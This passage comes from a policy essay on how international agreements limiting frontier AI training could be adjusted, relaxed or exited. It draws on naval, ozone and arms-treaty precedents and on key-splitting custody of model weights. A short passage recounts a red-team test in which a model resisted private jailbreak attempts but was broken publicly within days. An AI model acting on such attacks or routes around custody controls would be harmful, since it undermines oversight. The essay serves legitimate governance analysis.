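Britain, the Netherlands and Germany still run Urenco under a 1970 treaty. Custodians of AI models would have to revise their rules sooner. Better training methods would soon let developers train a successor without exceeding a fixed FLOP limit, and a new technique could make FLOP the wrong thing to measure. A country outside the arrangement could also catch up, and members might then want to leave.

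Governments usually change a treaty by negotiating a new text, which each of them must ratify. The Washington Naval Treaty, which limited five powers' battleships, took effect 18 months after they signed it in February 1922. The table shows how such delays would affect a limit on training. The last two columns give the factor by which the computation needed for a given capability would fall during the delay if efficiency improved threefold or sixfold a year.

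| How the limit changes | Delay | At 3 a year | At 6 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| A standing body votes | 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Members adjust it by vote, at the Montreal Protocol's speed | 14 months | 3.6 | 8 |
| Every member ratifies a new text, at the Washington treaty's speed | 18 months | 5 | 15 |
| Members review it after a five-year term | 60 months | 243 | 7,800 |

### Changing a limit by vote

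The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, has a quicker way to revise its rules than adopting a new treaty text. The United Nations Environment Programme's *Article 2*, which contains the protocol's rules on control measures, allows the parties to adjust the limits on chemicals already listed. The secretariat must circulate a proposal at least six months before the meeting. The parties must try for consensus, but if they fail, two thirds of those voting can decide, as long as they include a majority of the developing countries that have special terms and a majority of the other countries. The decision binds all parties, including those that voted against it, and normally takes effect six months after the official notice.

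The parties have adjusted the Montreal Protocol many times. UNEP's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists rounds in 1992, 1995 and 1997, among others. According to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), countries agreed the first set in London on 29 June 1990, and it took effect on 7 March 1991. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (1996) records a similar gap of eight months for changes adopted in December 1995. Including the six months before the meeting, the process takes about 14 months.

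The parties can also vote to change the "ozone depleting potentials", which convert a tonne of one chemical into its equivalent in another. Custodians could similarly leave the limit at 10²⁷ FLOP using 2026 methods and vote every few months on how many of those FLOP one current FLOP is worth. They would still have to agree on an estimate, and published estimates range from a factor of 3 to a factor of 60 per year.

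Adding a new chemical to the protocol requires an amendment, which is slower than an adjustment and binds only the countries that ratify it. Under a similar division for AI, lowering the limit on training computation would count as an adjustment, but a new limit on perplexity, or on the computation used to run a model, would probably count as an amendment. This would be awkward because custodians would need an amendment most urgently just after a new method had made the old limit useless.

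A small standing body could act faster. MIRI argues that its agreement is most flexible if few parties have to consent to a change, and would let its Executive Council alter the limits while the agreement is in force. Either Washington or Beijing could block the change. The council would also have little time. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, four times MIRI's limit. Unless the research ban worked, developers could train an equally good model within the limit after nine months if training efficiency improved sixfold a year, or after fifteen months if it improved threefold.

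Under MacAskill's draft, the United States could apparently raise or lower the limit alone. If it raised the limit to 10³⁰ FLOP, American companies could train frontier models outside the project without a permit, and the monopoly would end without a treaty amendment. The founders could prevent this by letting a simple majority lower the limit but requiring two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders to raise it.

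### Deciding when to relax a limit

Finke (2026) asks when members should loosen such an agreement in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper for a July workshop in Seoul. He assumes that the NATO countries and China have agreed to a limit on training computation like MIRI's, while a few less capable states stay outside. He also assumes that members cannot switch off one another's data centres, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations. He calls any condition for raising the limit a relaxation condition, and any condition for permanently ending the agreement a termination condition.

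He looked for precedents in nine treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, missile defence, the ozone layer and the climate. None lists criteria that would end the treaty entirely once countries had met them. Some have a fixed term. START, the 1991 treaty between the United States and the Soviet Union on long-range nuclear weapons, ran for 15 years and allowed a five-year extension. The Biological Weapons Convention and the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty have no end date. Their rules on ending obligations mostly cover how a dissatisfied member may leave.

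Arms treaties usually require a departing member to cite "extraordinary events" that threaten its supreme interests. The United States did so when it left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, because it wanted defences against terrorists and hostile states. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, though many members still do not accept that it has left. Russia suspended its part in New START, the successor to START, while the treaty was still in force. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has the strictest withdrawal terms. A member must give 12 months' notice, and if it is at war it remains bound until the war ends. No nuclear-armed state has signed that treaty, so these terms have not been tested on one.

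Finke judges possible conditions by four tests, which he ranks in this order:

1. Accuracy: members meet the condition only when the risks really have fallen, even if companies or governments try to manipulate it.
2. Preservation of sovereignty: a member that changes its mind has a plausible way out.
3. Verifiability: everyone can tell whether members have met the condition.
4. Precedent: earlier treaties have used it successfully.

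He rates seven candidates:

| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | Low | High | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | Medium | High | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | High | Low | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
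| Progress in preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| A later body specifies the conditions | Not rated | High | Not rated | Medium |

A time limit does badly on accuracy because AI developers who expected the agreement to lapse would spend its last months preparing to train. If the condition were an absence of incidents, anyone who wanted to keep the limits could cause an incident. Finke rates this condition highly verifiable, although he notes that people may disagree about whether an AI system or its user caused the harm. His scores are his own qualitative judgements, and the verifiability score for this condition looks generous.

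Progress in preparedness, which covers safety research and society's ability to cope, is the only candidate with a high score for accuracy. A council of experts might declare that alignment methods work, or require a model to withstand attempts to make it produce harmful output. Finke describes a system that nobody broke on all ten test cases in 3,000 hours of such attempts. When its developers opened the test to the public, several people broke it on all ten within five days. Members who had relaxed their limits after the private test would have done so too early.

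A global project is an odd condition for lifting the limits, because shared custodians who trained models together would meet it from the start. Finke warns that such a project could become powerful relative to any one member. If the condition required a particular state to join, that state could keep the limits in force by staying out.

Finke recommends postponing the choice of conditions. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions that deal with rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If members could not agree, they could extend the agreement by two years or let it end. Finke bases this approach on the Vienna Convention of 1985, in which countries promised to research the ozone problem and left binding limits to the Montreal Protocol two years later. Because AI moves faster, Finke would impose the limits at once and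 postpone only the rules for relaxing them.

A member that wanted the limits to end could reject every proposed condition and then refuse the extension. Finke suggests that a subset of members could decide instead, which would weaken that tactic. His plan would also need a separate procedure for lowering the limit, because five years of better methods would leave it far too loose.

### Why four months' notice

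Finke would let a member withdraw after extraordinary events with four months' notice, which he bases on how long a data centre takes to build. If an outside country that had been far behind bought enough chips for a training run at the limit and started building a data centre for them, he thinks members should be free to train again before it was finished. He assumes that the limit is roughly what one American data centre contributes to a frontier run. According to the Epoch AI data he uses, the shortest planned construction time for a gigawatt site is 12 months, but one developer completed a frontier facility in about four, and Finke chose the shorter time.

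That is brief for a treaty, since roughly seven in ten of the 86 international agreements in an earlier study have a longer notice period. It also works only if members notice the building site immediately. If they found it two months into construction, the outsider could start training two months before they could. Finke notes that the figure would change if members could monitor chips well enough to anticipate the site, or if construction became faster. Without a capable outsider, he would include no withdrawal clause at all.

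He cites the relative success of the Washington treaty to support that last view, but the treaty is a mixed precedent. No government could leave for its first 13 years, and then one government ended it for all of them.

### A treaty that governed successors

The *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (His Majesty's Stationery Office, 1924) regulated future battleships in more detail than any AI proposal regulates future models. It allowed the United States and the British Empire 525,000 tons each of replacement battleships and similar large warships, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. No new ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns wider than 16 inches.

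Each new ship had to replace an old one. A power could replace a ship 20 years after its completion and start building the replacement three years before that. With a few exceptions, nobody could start a replacement for ten years from November 1921. Governments had to tell one another when they authorised, began and finished each replacement, and how large it would be. They had to start disabling the old ship by the day they completed its successor and scrap it within 18 months of that day. They could improve existing ships' defences against aircraft and submarines, but with a few exceptions they could not give them better guns or side armour. An AI agreement could similarly allow custodians to fine-tune a held model for safety but not for ability.

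The powers treated aircraft carriers differently because the technology was new. They classed existing carriers as experimental and allowed their replacement at any age, within a limit on total tonnage. Cruisers were limited to 10,000 tons each but not in number, and the navies then competed to build cruisers of that size. AI developers would have the same reason to train many models just below a compute threshold.

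The treaty had no inspectors, but battleships took years to build in shipyards that foreigners could watch. Custodians could copy the rule that ties scrapping a predecessor to completing its successor, but they could not verify that a model file had been deleted.

The powers agreed to hold a conference eight years after the treaty took effect to address technical change. They later extended the pause in building, promising in the London Naval Treaty of 1930, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, to start no replacement battleships from 1931 to 1936.

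The Washington treaty was to run until at least the end of 1936 and would end for all five powers two years after any one of them gave notice. Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the last day on which notice could end the treaty in 1936. The formal letter, in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), gives only the article and the date. In a separate note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, Saito explained that his government wanted to abolish the fixed ratios between navies. It had asked the other powers to give notice jointly, but none agreed. He promised that Japan did not intend to expand its navy and said it hoped for a new treaty. In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, the US secretary of state, Hull (1934), expressed regret but accepted that any nation had the right not to renew.

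A fixed share may persuade the strongest state to sign, but it also gives a rising state a reason to leave. Japan accepted three fifths of the American naval tonnage in 1922 and rejected the ratio twelve years later. China would be in a similar position if it joined MacAskill's project, because it could never buy enough votes to outvote the founders.

Ending the treaty for everyone when one power left had an advantage, since no power had to keep its promises while another built ships. The two years' notice was also proportionate, because it covered two thirds of the three years that the replacement rules allowed for building a battleship. By the same proportion, a six-month training run would call for four months' notice, which is also Finke's figure.

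### Interim terms that may become permanent

MacAskill's draft treaty is explicitly interim. Members must agree on definitive terms within five years of the project developing AGI, or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. If people disagree about whether an AI system counts as AGI, an expert committee decides. The idea of interim terms comes from Intelsat, where, as Forethought notes, the United States got favourable terms quickly in return for a promise to renegotiate.

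Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) gives reasons for an expiry date. If AI began to improve itself very fast, the first project to build AGI might gain so large an advantage that it became a world government in practice. Nobody yet knows how to design a good world government, and people could do it better later with the help of advanced AI. The note therefore favours a time-limited structure with a binding duty to renegotiate. It also favours fixed voting weights, since a state might otherwise gain votes by creating digital citizens, but it concedes that these weights could become very disproportionate as populations changed, which is another reason to revisit them.

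The same argument shows why the duty might fail. The project would reach the talks with far more power than it had when it began, and the members with the most votes would have the least reason to change the terms. Five years is also a long time if the decisive advances take months. The draft has no rule on who appoints the expert committee or what happens if the talks fail. If the interim terms then continued, the United States could keep its majority by refusing every alternative. Under Finke's plan, the limits would lapse instead, which would favour members who wanted to train freely.

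A better default would be unattractive to everyone. For example, missing the deadline could bar the project from starting new training runs and make opening any model require all nine keys. The founders would have to build this into the machines while the smaller ones still had bargaining power.

### When a member leaves

The draft treaty has no withdrawal clause. Finke quotes the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties (not the one on ozone), which applies in such cases. A member could leave if all the others consented, if the parties had meant to allow withdrawal, or if the nature of the treaty implied a right to withdraw. It could also cite an unforeseen, fundamental change of circumstances that radically altered its obligations. Finke thinks an outsider's realistic chance of overtaking the members might qualify. The United States has never ratified the convention, and no court could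 make it stay in the treaty.

Suppose the Netherlands left first. It would keep its part of the key, which is useless by itself. The other eight founders would still need six parts to open the model, so three of them could now block it, where four were needed before. To make the Dutch part useless even in combination with others, they would have to open the model, encrypt it with a new key, split that key among themselves, and erase their old parts. Once four of them had erased their old parts, at most five would remain, too few to open any old copy of the encrypted model.

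Departures can also shift control. If Germany left as well and the founders kept the two-thirds rule, five of the remaining seven could open the model, so the five English-speaking founders could do it on their own.

An American withdrawal would be much harder. Suppose the United States gave notice halfway through the example 174-day run, which uses a cluster of 200,000 chips on American soil. The table lists what each side would probably end up with and a clause that could settle the matter beforehand.

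| Asset | Without a clause | Possible clause |
|---|---|---|
| Sealed models | The United States has one part in nine and can't read them | The leaver erases its part, and the others split a new key |
| Models running for customers | Whoever controls the building can copy the readable weights | Machines on the leaver's soil stop running them on the day of notice |
| Chips | Each host keeps those on its soil, though kill switches may stop them | The host buys them at an agreed price, and the switches stay on until it pays |
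| Code, data and experiment records | Whoever has copies keeps them | The project stores full copies in several countries from the start |
| Staff | Engineers keep what they know and can work for either side | No government may recall or detain staff, and secrecy duties outlast the treaty |

Chips would give the other founders little financial leverage. The United States would have paid for 52 percent of the project and would host 50 percent of its computing, so if it kept the chips on its soil, it would have nearly the share it paid for. A small founder that had paid for 1.875 percent of the project would do better, since it would have 6.25 percent of the chips if the eight founders other than the United States hosted equal amounts.

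A departing founder might keep access to the project's models, because it could qualify as a non-member in good standing, but it would lose its vote and its right to buy frontier chips.

### Who owns a half-trained successor

On paper, the project owns the models it produces, presumably including half-trained ones. But by day 87 the run would have used 1.5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, five times as much as training the held model took, and the cluster would contain readable weights, a readable checkpoint, the code and the data. The United States could finish the run in another 87 days and, in practice, own a successor that nobody else could use.

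The other eight would have sealed checkpoints from the same run, and any six of them could open one. They would also have the other half of the project's computing, but it would be spread across several countries and probably in use serving customers. If they gathered enough chips, there would be two versions of the successor. They could use the kill switches on the American cluster, but American engineers might already have copied the checkpoint and could continue training on private machines.

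The founders could agree in advance on one of four outcomes:

- The remaining members keep the model, and the leaver erases every readable copy under inspection.
- Both sides get a copy, which removes the reason to seize it but rewards leaving.
- Both sides destroy it, which only works if they trust each other not to hide a checkpoint.
- The run finishes under joint control during the notice period, and the founders seal the result before the withdrawal takes effect.

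The last option seems the most workable, because inspectors and key holders would already be in place. Four months' notice would cover the 87 days that remained in the example, but not a run that had begun a week before the notice. The treaty could therefore forbid new runs after a notice and delay withdrawal until the current run ended, much as the treaty banning nuclear weapons delays withdrawal until a war ends. The delay conflicts with Finke's reason for a short notice period, since a member that feared an outsider would want to leave at once. The founders could ease the conflict by letting the whole group raise its limits in that emergency, so that no member had to leave to respond.

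A member that leaves should also remain under the limit on new training for a fixed time afterward. Otherwise it could prepare its data and small experiments during the notice period and start its own frontier run the day it left. With a cluster like the one in the example, it would have its own successor about ten months after giving notice. The other members could enforce this clause against a small country by withholding chips, but they could hardly enforce it against the United States.
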